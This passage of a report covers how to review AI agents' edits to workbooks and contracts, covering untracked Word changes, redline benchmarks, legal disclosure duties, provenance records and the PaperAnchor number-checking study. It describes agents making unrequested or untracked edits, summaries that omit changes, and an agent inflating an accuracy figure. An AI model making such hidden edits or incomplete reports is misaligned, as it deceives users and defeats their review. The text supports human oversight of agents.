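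In November 2026, Cheng proposed two ways to combine static analysis with language models. A static analyzer could check the formulas a model writes before the user sees them, and send them back for revision if it finds errors. It could also handle well-defined parts of a request, such as checking whether a formula is correct, and leave the rest to the model. The first approach would suit an agent that edits workbooks, because the agent could fix mechanical faults before handing over the file.

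Cheng has not yet shown that this finds more errors. The published tests cover a related technique that gives a model a summary of a sheet's data types and formula patterns before any detailed contents. Without the summary, the model gave at least one wrong answer in three attempts on 22 of 50 requests. With it, the model answered 16 of those 22 correctly every time. These results support giving models a better view of the formulas, but Cheng's company sells the software, and the tests did not measure error detection.

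### Why a baseline should make pattern checks more useful

The tools in these trials had no approved earlier version of the spreadsheet to compare against. A reviewer who has one can run the same tool on both versions and read only the new warnings. If the approved version produces 200 warnings and the edited workbook produces the same 200 plus three more, the reviewer can start with those three. This comparison should remove most false alarms, because an unusual but deliberate formula triggers the same warning in both versions.

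Pattern checks may also work better on agents' collateral changes than they did on the students' errors. An overwritten formula or a shifted reference often breaks a pattern that was intact in the baseline. Most of the students' errors were mistaken plans, which a tool could not recognise from the formulas alone.

Both arguments are inferences, since no published trial seems to have measured how well these tools work with a baseline. A good formula diff would list most of the same changes, so the tools may add little when an edit affects only a few cells. They should help more when the diff runs to hundreds of lines, or when the agent has added a block of formulas with no counterpart in the baseline. In a new block, a pattern check can find the one row that differs from the rest.

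## Checking an edited contract

A reviewer has to compare an edited contract's wording with the baseline and read what changed, because a contract has no totals to recalculate. Tracked changes include only the edits the agent recorded. To find the rest, the reviewer makes two copies of the edited file, rejects all tracked changes in one, accepts them all in the other, and compares both copies with the baseline.

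### How a few words change an obligation

Each of these invented edits leaves a grammatical sentence that a reader could easily approve:

| Edit | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall" becomes "may" | Supplier shall back up the data daily. | Supplier may back up the data daily. | Client can no longer insist on backups |
| "And" becomes "or" | Client may terminate if Supplier delivers late and does not deliver within 10 further days. | Client may terminate if Supplier delivers late or does not deliver within 10 further days. | One late delivery is enough |
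| A qualifier disappears | Either party may terminate for material breach. | Either party may terminate for breach. | A trivial breach is enough |
| A condition disappears | Client shall pay the final instalment once the system passes its tests. | Client shall pay the final instalment. | Client owes the money even if the system fails |
| An exception appears | Employee releases all claims. | Employee releases all claims except for breach of contract. | Employee can still sue |

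The last row resembles a real case, the Sixth Circuit's *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985). The retailer Dayton-Hudson dismissed John Hand, a lawyer, and offered him $38,000 to give up all claims against it. Hand retyped the company's release on the same model of typewriter, with identical headings and paragraphs, and added an exception for age discrimination and breach of contract. The company's representative signed it, and Hand later sued on those two grounds.

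An edit to one clause can change the meaning of another. Suppose a contract limits the supplier's liability to "the Fees", and defines Fees as the subscription and installation charges. The client has paid $120,000 for the subscription and $380,000 for installation, so the limit is $500,000. If an agent deletes "and installation" from the definition, the limit falls to $120,000, even though the wording of the liability clause hasn't changed.

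A new clause can have a similar effect by making a cross-reference point to the wrong clause, as can happen with cell references in a workbook. Suppose the limit on the supplier's liability does not apply to "breach of clause 9", which covers confidentiality. If an agent inserts an insurance clause just before it, insurance becomes clause 9 and confidentiality becomes clause 10. If the reference was typed as plain text, it still reads "clause 9", so the supplier now has unlimited liability for breaching the insurance clause and limited liability for breaching confidentiality.

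An order of precedence determines which document prevails when two conflict. If an order form that requires a service to be available 99.9% of the time takes precedence over general terms that require 99%, reversing that precedence lowers the required availability without changing either number.

An edit to one clause can weaken another clause far away in the contract. Ezel's *CABAR 2013-05-20* reproduces Formal Opinion 2013-189, in which an ethics committee of the State Bar of California discusses a hypothetical sale of a company for $5 million. A section near the front of the 50-page draft allocates $2 million of the price to the seller's promise not to compete. Another section, near the back, limits the buyer's remedy for a broken promise to the return of that amount. Changing the $2 million to $1 makes the promise almost worthless without changing the section that contains the promise.

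### How Word records insertions, deletions and moves

Word's file format is a published standard, ECMA-376. When somebody changes 60 days to 45 with tracking on, the file keeps both numbers. In simplified form, the record looks like this:

```
<w:del w:id="1" w:author="Agent" w:date="2026-12-01T09:00:00Z">
  <w:r><w:delText>60</w:delText></w:r>
</w:del>
<w:ins w:id="2" w:author="Agent" w:date="2026-12-01T09:00:00Z">
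  <w:r><w:t>45</w:t></w:r>
</w:ins>
```

When a tracked change in Word replaces 60 with 45, rejecting it removes the 45 and turns the 60 back into ordinary text, while accepting it removes the 60 and keeps the 45. Neither command affects text outside the tracked change, so an untracked edit stays in the contract either way.

Word stores a tracked move as two copies of the passage, the old one in a `w:moveFrom` element and the new one in `w:moveTo`, linked by markers that share a name. The .docx standard does not require the copies to match. If a script changes "shall" to "may" in the new copy, Word can display the paragraph as moved without marking the altered word, so a reviewer should compare both copies of any moved clause.

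Tracked changes have separate marks for formatting, which store the previous font or paragraph settings, and for inserted and deleted table rows. But the standard has no mark for a change to a list's starting number or number format. A script that makes a list start at 2 instead of 1 can therefore renumber every clause without leaving a tracked change.

A separate element, `w:trackRevisions`, turns tracking on. It makes Word record edits but does not require scripts to record theirs, so a file with tracking on may still contain unrecorded edits.

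### Why a redline can mislead

An edit made with tracking off looks like original text, and so does a tracked edit that someone accepted before sending the file. The recipient can detect either one only by comparing the file with an earlier version.

A redline can also mark too much. Suppose a user asks for 24 hours to become 48 in this clause:

```
Supplier shall notify Client of any security incident within 24 hours of
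discovering it, shall give Client a written report on its cause within ten
days, and shall pay the cost of informing every person whose data the
incident exposed.
```

Suppose an agent changes a number in a 40-word paragraph by replacing the whole paragraph, and also changes "shall pay" to "may pay". The redline strikes out 40 words and inserts 40, so it marks the 38 unchanged words along with the two that changed. A word-by-word comparison would mark only the number and the verb.

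AI models are more likely than lawyers to produce such redlines. RedlineBench, a 2026 benchmark from the companies Crosby and micro1, compares models with attorneys in simulated negotiations over software contracts. It counts an edit as a block edit if it touches at least 30% of a paragraph:

| Who made the redline | Share of block edits | Average length of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 51.4% | 101 characters |
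| Claude Fable 5 | 62.3% | 318 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.2% | 464 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.8% | 518 characters |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 510 characters |

The attorneys made about three short edits in each paragraph they touched, while the models usually made one long edit. GPT-5.5 made almost as many edits per contract as the attorneys, but its edits were five times as long, so a reader had much more marked text to check. Some of the difference may come from disagreement about what to change, because the models chose their own edits.

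If an agent changes the font throughout a contract, hundreds of formatting marks can surround one deleted condition. Hiding these marks helps on a first reading, but the reviewer should look at them once before approval, because formatting can also change what the contract appears to say. Word can format text as hidden, which removes it from the normal view and the printed page. If an agent hides "undisputed" this way with tracking on, Word records a formatting change and no deletion.

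Word's Simple Markup view shows the new text with a line in the margin, and No Markup shows it without any marks. The changes are still pending in both views. To see deleted words, a reviewer needs the All Markup view, with insertions and deletions turned on in the display options.

### The reject-all and accept-all tests

Suppose a user asks an agent to cut the notice period in a services contract from 60 to 45 days. The baseline contains these two clauses:

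```
8.1   Client shall pay each undisputed invoice within 30 days of receipt.
12.2  Either party may end this agreement on 60 days' written notice.
```

The user asks the agent to change 60 to 45. The agent makes that change with tracking on, but it also deletes "undisputed" from clause 8.1 without tracking the deletion. The redline shows only the change the user asked for.

| Version | Clause 8.1 | Clause 12.2 | Differences from the baseline |
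|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "each undisputed invoice" | 60 days | None |
| All changes rejected | "each invoice" | 60 days | "undisputed" is missing |
| All changes accepted | "each invoice" | 45 days | "undisputed" is missing, and 60 has become 45 |

If the agent had tracked every edit, the copy with all changes rejected would match the baseline. It does not, so the missing word is an untracked edit. If the supplier bills $50,000 for work that the client says never took place, the original wording lets the client withhold payment during the dispute, but the edited wording makes the whole sum due within 30 days.

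The full procedure takes five steps:

1. Keep the file as the agent returned it, and make two copies.
2. In the first copy, reject every tracked change and compare the result with the baseline. Treat every difference as an untracked edit.
3. In the second copy, accept every tracked change and compare the result with the baseline word by word. This list contains everything that will change if the parties sign, so check each item against the edit scope.
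4. Follow each changed definition, number and reference to every place that depends on it.
5. Read each changed clause from beginning to end in the copy with all changes accepted.

The second step is easy to skip by mistake. Word's Compare command treats tracked changes in a file as accepted, so comparing the agent's file directly with the baseline performs only the third step. The resulting list includes the missing "undisputed" but does not separate it from the changes that the agent disclosed.

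Separating tracked from untracked changes is useful even when the reviewer plans to read the whole list. A tracked change outside the edit scope may be a misunderstanding, but the reviewer can at least see it in the redline. An untracked change means the redline is unreliable, so the reviewer should not use it to check anything else in the file.

The third step also shrinks block edits, because the software recalculates the differences. In the security clause, it would show two small changes instead of 80 marked words.

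### When the baseline already has tracked changes

Drafts under negotiation often contain the other side's tracked changes. Rejecting all changes in the agent's file would undo those too, so comparing it with the baseline would show differences that the agent did not cause. The reviewer should therefore make two copies of both the baseline and the agent's file, one with all changes rejected and one with all changes accepted, then compare the two rejected copies and the two accepted copies.

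Both comparisons are necessary. Suppose the other side has proposed adding "up to a limit of $10,000", and the agent accepts this without permission. With all changes accepted, both versions contain the limit, so the comparison shows no difference. With all changes rejected, the limit disappears from the baseline but stays in the agent's file, which exposes the unauthorised acceptance.

Comparing the copies with tracked changes rejected can also miss edits. If the agent changes a word inside the other side's pending insertion without tracking the edit, rejecting the insertion removes the changed word too. The reviewer can see that edit only by comparing the copies with tracked changes accepted.

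### Following a change through the contract

A comparison of the two versions lists the changed words but not the unchanged clauses that depend on them. In the example, suppose clause 12.5 in both versions gives the supplier 50 days from the date of the notice to return the client's data. Under the original 60-day notice period, the client got its data back at least ten days before the agreement ended. Cutting the period to 45 days lets the supplier keep the data until five days after the end, when its duty to provide support has already expired.

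To check a definition, the reviewer searches the accepted copy for the defined term and reads each clause that contains it, including those in schedules. The search should cover singular, plural and lower-case forms, since "services" may differ in meaning from "Services". If one term's definition contains another term, the reviewer has to search for both. In the liability example, someone who searched for "Fees" would quickly find the liability limit.

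To check cross-references, the reviewer can select the text in a spare copy, press F9 to update the fields, and see which clause numbers change. If Word displays a message that it cannot find the reference source, the bookmark is missing. Typed references do not update, so the reviewer looks up each one in the baseline and checks that it still points to a clause on the same subject in the edited contract. Software can help find inconsistent terms and wrong references, but only one model in *ContractScrub*, a 2026 benchmark, found more than 60% of such errors on average.

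The last step, reading each changed clause in full, catches conflicts between an edit and the words around it, which are hard to see in a list of differences. An added "unless" may reverse the effect of a sentence that already contains "not", and a new sentence may repeat an obligation with a different deadline.

### What comparison tools miss

Tracked changes, Word's Compare command and a plain-text comparison have different weaknesses. The table describes how they treat the parts of a contract that most often cause trouble:

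| Part | Tracked changes | Word's Compare | Plain-text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Marks for inserted and deleted rows, if the agent added them | Covers tables if the option is on | Can lose which column a figure belongs to |
| Footnotes | Separate marks, outside the body text | Covers footnotes if the option is on | May leave them out, depending on the converter |
| Fields | No mark if a script replaces a field with typed text | Covers fields if the option is on | Sees only the displayed result |
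| Clause numbers | No mark for a changed list definition | Later clauses can change number without a mark | Includes them if the converter writes them out |

Word's Compare has options for headers, text boxes, comments, moves, capital letters and spacing. They should all be on for a contract. For example, changing "Services" to "services" can take the word outside its definition in the contract.

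No single comparison covers both fields and clause numbers well. To check fields, the reviewer can press Alt+F9 in Word to show the codes behind them in both versions. A working cross-reference then appears as a code, while a typed "7.2" stays as it is. To check clause numbers, the reviewer can save a copy of each version from Word as plain text, which writes the automatic numbers into the text, and compare the copies.

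Home-made tools can easily mishandle tracked changes. The converter Pandoc accepts them by default, so its output contains the new wording but doesn't mark it as new. The Python library python-docx omits both tracked insertions and tracked deletions from a paragraph's text. It would return the notice clause as "on  days' written notice", with no number. An agent that reads a redline this way could misunderstand the contract before making its first edit.

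Many law firms use comparison software, such as Litera Compare or Draftable. No independent test seems to have measured how many changes these products miss. An office can run its own test by making ten known changes to an old contract, including one in a footnote, one in a table, one replaced field and one altered list number. It can then check by hand for the kinds of change the tool did not report.

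Even a simple comparison is better than trusting the other side's assurance that a document is its usual form. The ethics committee of the Nassau County Bar Association in New York considered lawyers who alter "standard" documents without saying so. It concluded that such a change would be almost impossible to find without comparing the document with the standard form word for word.

### Tests of AI systems that edit contracts

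*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight agents on 642 Word editing tasks and checked the results through Word itself. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 87.1% of the tasks, about as well as three people, who averaged 82.8%. The other seven agents scored far lower. The second-best, Codex with GPT-5.6, passed 66.7% and produced no document or an invalid one in 18.4% of its tasks.

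These checks cover more than appearance. If an agent types "1." and "2." in front of two paragraphs, the result looks like a numbered list, but Word will not renumber it when someone adds an item. Park and colleagues count this as a failure. In a contract, typed clause numbers would become wrong the next time someone inserted a clause.

Opus 5 produced 59 valid documents that failed a check. Most had a wrong setting or a wrong internal structure, such as footnotes numbered 1, 2, 3 instead of a, b, c. In four, Opus 5 changed the wrong target, and in one it made an unrequested change. That is fewer than one task in 100, but the true rate of unrequested changes could be higher, because the checks for each task cover only selected parts of the document. The test documents were also artificial and contained little besides the material for the task.

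RedlineBench tests a separate matter, whether an agent makes good legal decisions. Three AI judges scored each model's redline against criteria written by attorneys. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50.5%. All four models did worst when making the opening edits to a clean contract, where GPT-5.5 scored 30.3%, even though attorneys agreed most about what mattered at that stage.

The models also accepted too many of the other side's edits. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. Someone who asks an agent to respond to a redline should therefore review each acceptance as carefully as a new edit. Accepting an edit removes its change marks, which makes a bad acceptance harder to find later.

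Models also differ in how much they rewrite. In *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas (2026) asked models to correct legally invalid clauses while changing their meaning as little as possible. GPT-5 made markedly more unnecessary changes than Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, although its corrections were about as effective legally. A test of legal validity alone would not have detected this difference.

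Other tests miss silent changes of meaning. In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for the utility Con Edison to rewrite unacceptable clauses. A classifier judged 81.9% of the rewritten clauses acceptable, but the researchers had used the same classifier to train the system, and it was wrong about 15% of real revisions. They did not measure whether the rewritten clauses kept the terms nobody had objected to.

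In a February 2025 comparison by Vals AI, lawyers scored 79.7% on redlining, while the legal AI tools Harvey Assistant and Vincent AI scored 65.0% and 53.6%, respectively. Both tools have probably changed a great deal since then.

None of these tests seems to report how often an agent changes a contract without tracking the change. RedlineBench comes closest, but it calculates its figures on editing style from the tracked changes, and its agents edited through scripts they were given. An agent that writes its own scripts has more opportunity to make untracked edits.

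### Which wording counts after an undisclosed change

If the parties sign a contract that contains an unnoticed edit, a court may have to decide which wording binds them. In *Hand*, the court held that the lawyer had committed fraud by not telling the company about the changes. It then ordered reformation, which means it corrected the written release to the wording it should have had. The corrected release covered all of Hand's claims, so he lost the case. One of the three judges agreed with the result but doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to reform the release instead of cancelling it.

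The case settles little about an edit that nobody intended. Hand admitted that he had changed the release deliberately and wanted to "turn the tables" on the company, whereas a user who does not know what an agent changed has deceived no one. The Sixth Circuit also repeated the usual rule that people are responsible for contracts they sign, even if they have not read them, but it excused Dayton-Hudson because a trick had caused the failure to read. A company that forgot to compare two versions could not rely on that exception.

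The opinion's general rule, that Michigan courts normally reform a contract when both parties made the same mistake, may help more. If both parties had agreed that the client would pay only undisputed invoices, and both signed believing the contract still had that limit, the missing word looks like such a mistake. This is an inference, because *Hand* did not involve a shared mistake. The court required clear and convincing evidence that one side knew the document did not reflect the other's intention, and a party who blames an agent's edit should expect to need strong evidence too. The best evidence would be a baseline that both sides had approved in writing.

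A party asking a court to restore the original wording has a weaker case if the contract was still being negotiated, because there may have been no shared agreement to restore. The other side could say it read the new wording and was happy to sign it.

Courts elsewhere have also corrected altered documents. In *Equititrust Limited v Willaire Pty Ltd* (2012), a Supreme Court of Queensland judge ordered that a page be deleted from the schedule to a mortgage. According to the Queensland Law Society's *Taking unfair advantage of drafting errors*, a solicitor had not pointed out an amendment to a draft that the parties had settled, and the judge considered this unconscionable. The Queensland Court of Appeal later ruled on the case, so anyone relying on it also needs to read that decision.

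### What a lawyer must disclose

Under the American Bar Association's Informal Opinion 86-1518, a lawyer who receives a final contract from which the other side's lawyer has accidentally left out an agreed provision should tell the other lawyer, and does not need to ask the client first. The Maryland Bar Journal's *Correcting Errors* explains that the client has already decided to accept the provision, so there is no new decision to make.

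The Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Docket No. 1989-44* (1989) reached a different conclusion about a similar omission, which neither the lawyer nor the client had caused. According to the Maryland Bar Journal, the committee found no duty to tell the other side and said that the lawyer should inform the client and follow the client's instructions. The journal's writers side with the American Bar Association when the parties have already agreed on the terms.

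Both opinions concern the other side's mistake. If a lawyer's own agent deletes the word, the closest guidance is the second half of the California opinion about the company sale. There, the seller's lawyer deliberately changes the $2 million to $1 but accidentally sends a redline that doesn't show the change. The lawyer has done nothing unethical up to that point, but staying silent after discovering the defect may be deceit or active concealment.

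The committee softened this conclusion before publication. An earlier draft, the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, said that silence "is conduct that constitutes deceit", while the final version says that it "might be", depending on the facts. The opinion is advisory, and it concerns a lawyer who meant to make the change but accidentally failed to mark it. When an agent edits the contract, the change itself may also be an accident. The lawyer using the agent is then easier to excuse for what happened before the change was discovered, but has no better reason to stay silent afterwards.

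The draft also cites American Bar Association guidelines on settlement talks, which say that lawyers should correct mistakes they or their clients caused. This principle fits an agent's edit well, since the lawyer or client chose to use the agent. But applying it here extends it, because none of these opinions deals with software that changes a contract by itself.

A lawyer who misses a change may also have to tell the client. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors* reports that Formal Opinion 481 requires lawyers to tell current clients about material errors the lawyers have made. Missing an agent's deletion of "undisputed" could be a material error if the client now owes money that it could have withheld.

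California may soon make the duty to check more explicit. A comment in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules* (2026) would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on AI output they use for a client. The State Bar issued another version, the *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), after public comment, so the wording may still change. Such a rule would make it harder for a lawyer to blame the agent, but it would not decide which version of a contract binds the parties.

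These professional duties apply to lawyers. A manager who uses an AI agent to edit a contract is not bound by them, but can still commit fraud by knowingly hiding a change.

Disclosure is simplest before anyone signs. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* quotes a standard under which lawyers identify or otherwise point out every change from the previous draft. The Illinois rules contained no such provision, but the committee thought fairness required lawyers to disclose substantive changes. To disclose an agent's edits, the sender can attach a fresh comparison between the new file and the last version the other side received, instead of the agent's own redline. If the parties have already signed, they can restore the missing word in a short written amendment.

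## Tracing changes and figures to their source

Comparing a file with its baseline shows that a number or clause changed, but not who changed it, how they arrived at the new version or what supports it. For that, a reviewer needs provenance, a record of where a value or passage came from and who or what changed it. Office software keeps part of that record, but uploading or copying the file can erase some of it.

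### Three kinds of record

Suppose a company's lease sets the rent at $36,000 a quarter, and an analyst asks an agent to add the yearly cost to a budget. The agent types 36,000 into B3 and the formula `=B3*4` into B4, which shows 144,000. Three records could stand behind that figure:

| Record | Question it answers | Entry for the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Who or what changed the cell, and when? | The agent filled B3 and B4 on 1 December |
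| Derivation | Which inputs and steps produced the value? | B3 multiplied by 4 |
| Citation | Which source passage supports it? | Clause 4.1 of the lease, for the 36,000 in B3 |

An edit history can prove that the agent typed 36,000 without showing that the figure is in the lease. Even if a citation leads to the right clause, someone still has to check that cell B4 uses the number correctly.

Product labels can blur the difference between tracing how a number was derived and checking it against an outside source. Claude for Excel, an add-in from Anthropic, answers questions about a workbook with clickable "cell-level citations". These link to other cells in the same workbook, so they help to trace a derivation but do not show that an outside document supports the number.

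### The W3C provenance model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general model for such records. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a clause or a value. An activity, such as an edit or a recalculation, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is responsible for an activity or an entity, so in PROV the term covers people and organisations as well as AI models.

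Traced back from the result, the yearly rent looks like this in PROV's terms:

1. The 144,000 in B4 is an entity. A recalculation, which is an activity, produced it from two other entities, the 36,000 in B3 and the formula in B4.
2. An earlier activity, the editing session, produced both the number and the formula. It used the lease and the analyst's request.
3. The AI model carried out the session on behalf of the analyst. Both are agents in PROV's sense.
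4. The 36,000 derives from clause 4.1 of the signed lease, which is its primary source.

PROV also has separate terms for a revision and a quotation, so a record can show whether a clause was copied or rewritten.

The PROV model supplies a vocabulary but does not check anything, so a PROV record can accurately describe every step of a wrong calculation. An agent that writes its own record can also leave out a step, just as it can in a summary.

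### What Excel and Google Sheets record

Excel's Show Changes pane lists who changed a cell, when, and what the cell contained before. The pane covers the past 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*. It includes edits to values and formulas, so in the sales example it should list the constant that replaced June's tax formula, even though the cell still shows 20.

According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, the pane leaves out formatting, filtering, hidden cells, PivotTable operations, and edits to charts and other objects. The previous value can also be missing if an agent made the change through code or an add-in, so the entry for June might show the new 20 but not the formula it replaced. Excel may also clear the pane when someone uploads a file, saves a copy, replaces the file or edits it in an older version of Excel. If an agent edits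 a workbook with a script and uploads the result, the history can therefore be empty, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that nothing changed.

Any user can also use a reset command in Excel for the web to erase the list for everyone. Nobody can undo the reset, but earlier versions of the file remain in version history, so a reviewer can open one and compare it with the edited workbook.

Google Sheets keeps an edit history for each cell. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* warns that this history may omit added or deleted rows and columns, formatting, changes made by formulas, and anything from before someone restored an older version. So if someone edits January's sales and a formula updates the total, the total's history may not show the change. Google Docs can show who edited a selected passage, but only on certain business and education plans.

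A script that adds a tracked change to a Word contract also writes the author's name, so the name alone does not prove who made the edit.

### What agents record about their own edits

The Show Changes pane in Excel for the web now marks changes made with Copilot, according to *What is New in Excel for May 2026*, a repost of Microsoft's release notes. Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft began grouping these changes into summary cards for Windows users testing early versions. The cards make a long list easier to read, but a reviewer still has to open them because one overwritten formula can be among many harmless edits.

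While Copilot works in Excel, it highlights the changed cells and puts a green marker on the tabs of changed sheets. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* says these marks clear once the user is done, so a colleague who opens the file the next day won't see them.

Copilot cites the websites and connected services it uses, but Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel data sources* says the citations appear in the chat response. Someone who receives only the workbook may not get them. The person who asked for the edit should copy the source into a column beside the number.

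A chat is a poor place to keep the only explanation of why a figure changed. Claude for Excel stores its chat history in the user's browser and does not copy it to other devices. Anthropic deletes the inputs and outputs from its servers within 30 days, with some exceptions. The add-in's activity does not appear in the audit logs of Anthropic's Enterprise plan, but customers on that plan can retrieve sessions through a separate compliance interface if they have enabled it. Anthropic reports that some Windows users are missing their chat history after Microsoft's updates of September and October 2026.

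Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, an older help page, describes a more durable option. With session logging on, the agent adds a "Claude Log" sheet to the workbook and lists its actions there. The log is saved in the file, but the agent writes it, so it is no more trustworthy than any other summary by the agent. Reviewers should also expect the added sheet to appear in the diff.

| Record | What it holds | How long it lasts |
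|---|---|---|
| Excel's Show Changes | Cell, person, time and usually the previous value | 365 days, unless an upload, copy or reset clears it |
| Copilot's highlights | Which cells and sheets changed | Until the user is done with that round of edits |
| Claude for Excel's chat | The request and the agent's explanation | Until the user clears it, in one browser |
| Anthropic's server copy | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
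| Baseline | The whole approved file | As long as the office keeps it |

### Checking the agent's summary against the record

A user can ask Copilot what changes it has made to a workbook. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* says that Copilot reports only changes in the recorded history, and explains how users can inspect that history themselves. Checking Copilot's summary against the history is useful because Excel keeps the history separately from the agent's account. In the sales example, the summary might read "Updated January sales to 120" while the pane lists edits to B2, C7, C9 and C14, in which case the summary would have left out three of the four changes.

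The pane and the summary can agree and both be incomplete. If the agent hid a row, the pane would not list it, and neither would a summary based on the pane. A diff against the baseline should reveal the change if the comparison tool covers hidden rows, because the diff does not depend on what anyone recorded at the time.

An explanation of a formula also needs to be checked against the formula in the cell, which is the record of how the figure was derived. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that Copilot's explanations of formulas are fluent but can be inaccurate.

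### Checking a citation

A link beside a number shows that the agent named a source. The reviewer still has to open the source and answer six questions, and the rent figure could fail on any of them:

| Question | How the citation for $36,000 could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The company never signed the lease that the agent names |
| Does it contain the figure? | Clause 4.1 says $34,000 |
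| Is it the same quantity? | The $36,000 includes a service charge that the budget lists separately |
| Is it the same period? | The $36,000 covers six months |
| Is it the same unit? | The lease sets the rent in euros |
| Is it the authoritative version? | A later amendment raised the rent to $39,000 |

Lawyers have often failed to ask even the first question. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents in which AI-generated errors, such as invented cases, reached legal proceedings. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. A note next to the number, with the page and the date of the check, is better evidence that somebody looked than a policy is.

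Software can often answer the first two questions. Quantity, period and unit usually depend on the words around the figure, such as a table heading that says "in thousands". The reviewer has to look beyond the cited document to answer the last question. For example, a company may restate last year's revenue in this year's report, but the old report still contains the old figure.

### A correct citation that feeds a wrong formula

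Suppose the rent passes all six checks. The lease is genuine and current, and clause 4.1 sets the rent at $36,000 a quarter. But most of the budget's other costs are monthly, and this time the agent writes `=B3*12` in B4. The cell now shows a yearly rent of $432,000, which is $288,000 too high.

The citation is still accurate, so checking it again won't help. A recalculation test does not expose the mistake either, because doubling B3 doubles B4 whether the multiplier is 4 or 12. If the row is new, the baseline contains nothing to compare it with. The reviewer has to follow the derivation and carry the units along:

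$$36{,}000\ \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{quarter}} \times 4\ \frac{\text{quarters}}{\text{year}} = 144{,}000\ \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{year}}$$

Multiplying by 12 would be right only if the rent were monthly. A label such as "Rent per quarter" beside B3 makes the mistake much easier to see than "Rent" does.

### PaperAnchor

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), released in November 2026, ties each number in a document to the computation behind it. It is designed for AI agents that write research papers from experimental data. In its opening example, an agent rewrites a paragraph and changes an accuracy of 81.8%, the value in the data, to 84.8%. The new sentence reads just as well.

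For every number it adds or changes, the agent must also write a recipe, a few lines of code that compute the value from the raw data. One line of plain language states what the recipe computes. The software reruns the recipe and applies three rules:

- The result must round to the printed number.
- The recipe must read raw data that has not changed since the session began. This stops the agent from creating a file and then citing it. Written notes do not count as data, because they may be out of date.
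- The recipe may not contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

For a printed number $v$ with $d$ decimal places and a recipe that returns $r$, the first rule is:

$$|r - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-d}$$

A figure written to one decimal place has a tolerance of 0.05. The recipe in the example returns 81.8421, so 81.8 passes and 84.8 fails. When a figure fails, the agent receives a message with the recipe's value. It must check that the recipe computes the quantity described in the sentence and, if so, correct the number and leave the recipe unchanged.

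To find out when such a check should run, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers, up to six in each. Of these, 96 made the paper's own method look better. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to an AI-written review:

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent may run the check if it chooses | 2.96 | 6.6 |
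| Software refuses edits at random | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| A larger model audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic check sends a message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check blocks edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in the number from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

The random refusals serve as a control, since a refused edit might remove errors just by making the agent slow down and look again. These refusals removed few errors, so the benefit came from recomputing the number and telling the agent the result. Blocking the edit worked no better than sending a message and took more than twice as many turns.

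Sonnet did barely better with a check it had to remember to run than with no check. When the check was optional, a smaller Claude model left about one in seven planted errors in place and a larger one left none, though both took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci did not record whether these two models ran the check, so how much it helped them is unknown. With automatic messages, none of the three models left any planted errors. Sonnet also corrected every flattering error when its instructions said not to weaken the paper's main results.

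The zeros overstate how well the method would do in ordinary use, because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe. The agents' own mistakes are a harder test. Members of the research team recomputed 122 numbers by hand, deliberately including many that PaperAnchor had flagged. They found 16 errors, of which PaperAnchor had flagged 14. It had also flagged 27 correct numbers. In both misses, the recipe computed something close to what the sentence described. One counted 14 data series where the sentence meant 12 distinct ones. A reviewer who checks that a cited figure exists, but not what it measures, would miss the same kind of error.

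An earlier design searched the stored results for a matching value and caught only 3 of the 16 errors. A large set of files contains thousands of numbers, so a wrong number often resembles one of them. For the same reason, a reviewer should look for a cited figure in the exact passage that supports the claim, not just anywhere in a 200-page report.

Some early versions of the check failed silently. One timed out and did nothing, and another missed edits that the agent made through the command line. These failures looked like passes, so Nguyen and Bagci advise logging every run.

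### How far PaperAnchor carries to workbooks and contracts

No published test seems to have tried this method on office files. A workbook already contains something like recipes, in the formulas that compute its cells. But an agent can damage a formula, and then the recipe is wrong too. In the sales example, June's tax would fail the check because the 20 was typed in rather than computed. August's tax and the shortened total would pass, since each cell shows exactly what its formula computes. The yearly rent with the wrong multiplier would also pass.

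An office could avoid this problem by taking the recipes from the baseline, which amounts to automatically running the recalculation test described earlier after every edit. A person would still need to judge new formulas.

The finding about timing probably carries over more easily than the recipes do, though this is an inference from one study of research papers, with models from one company. A sentence in the prompt such as "check all formulas before you finish" relies on the agent to do the check. A script can instead run on every returned file and list new constants and changed formulas before anyone reads the agent's summary.

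Contracts usually have fewer figures to recompute than spreadsheets. Software could check the $500,000 liability limit in the earlier example by adding the two fees it is based on. A 30-day payment deadline is negotiated, so the closest equivalent is a citation to the email or term sheet in which the parties agreed on it. Software could confirm that the number is 30 in both documents and could block changes outside the edit scope, as RevGuard does, but neither check would necessarily catch the lost invoice condition.

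### Why omissions leave no trace in the output

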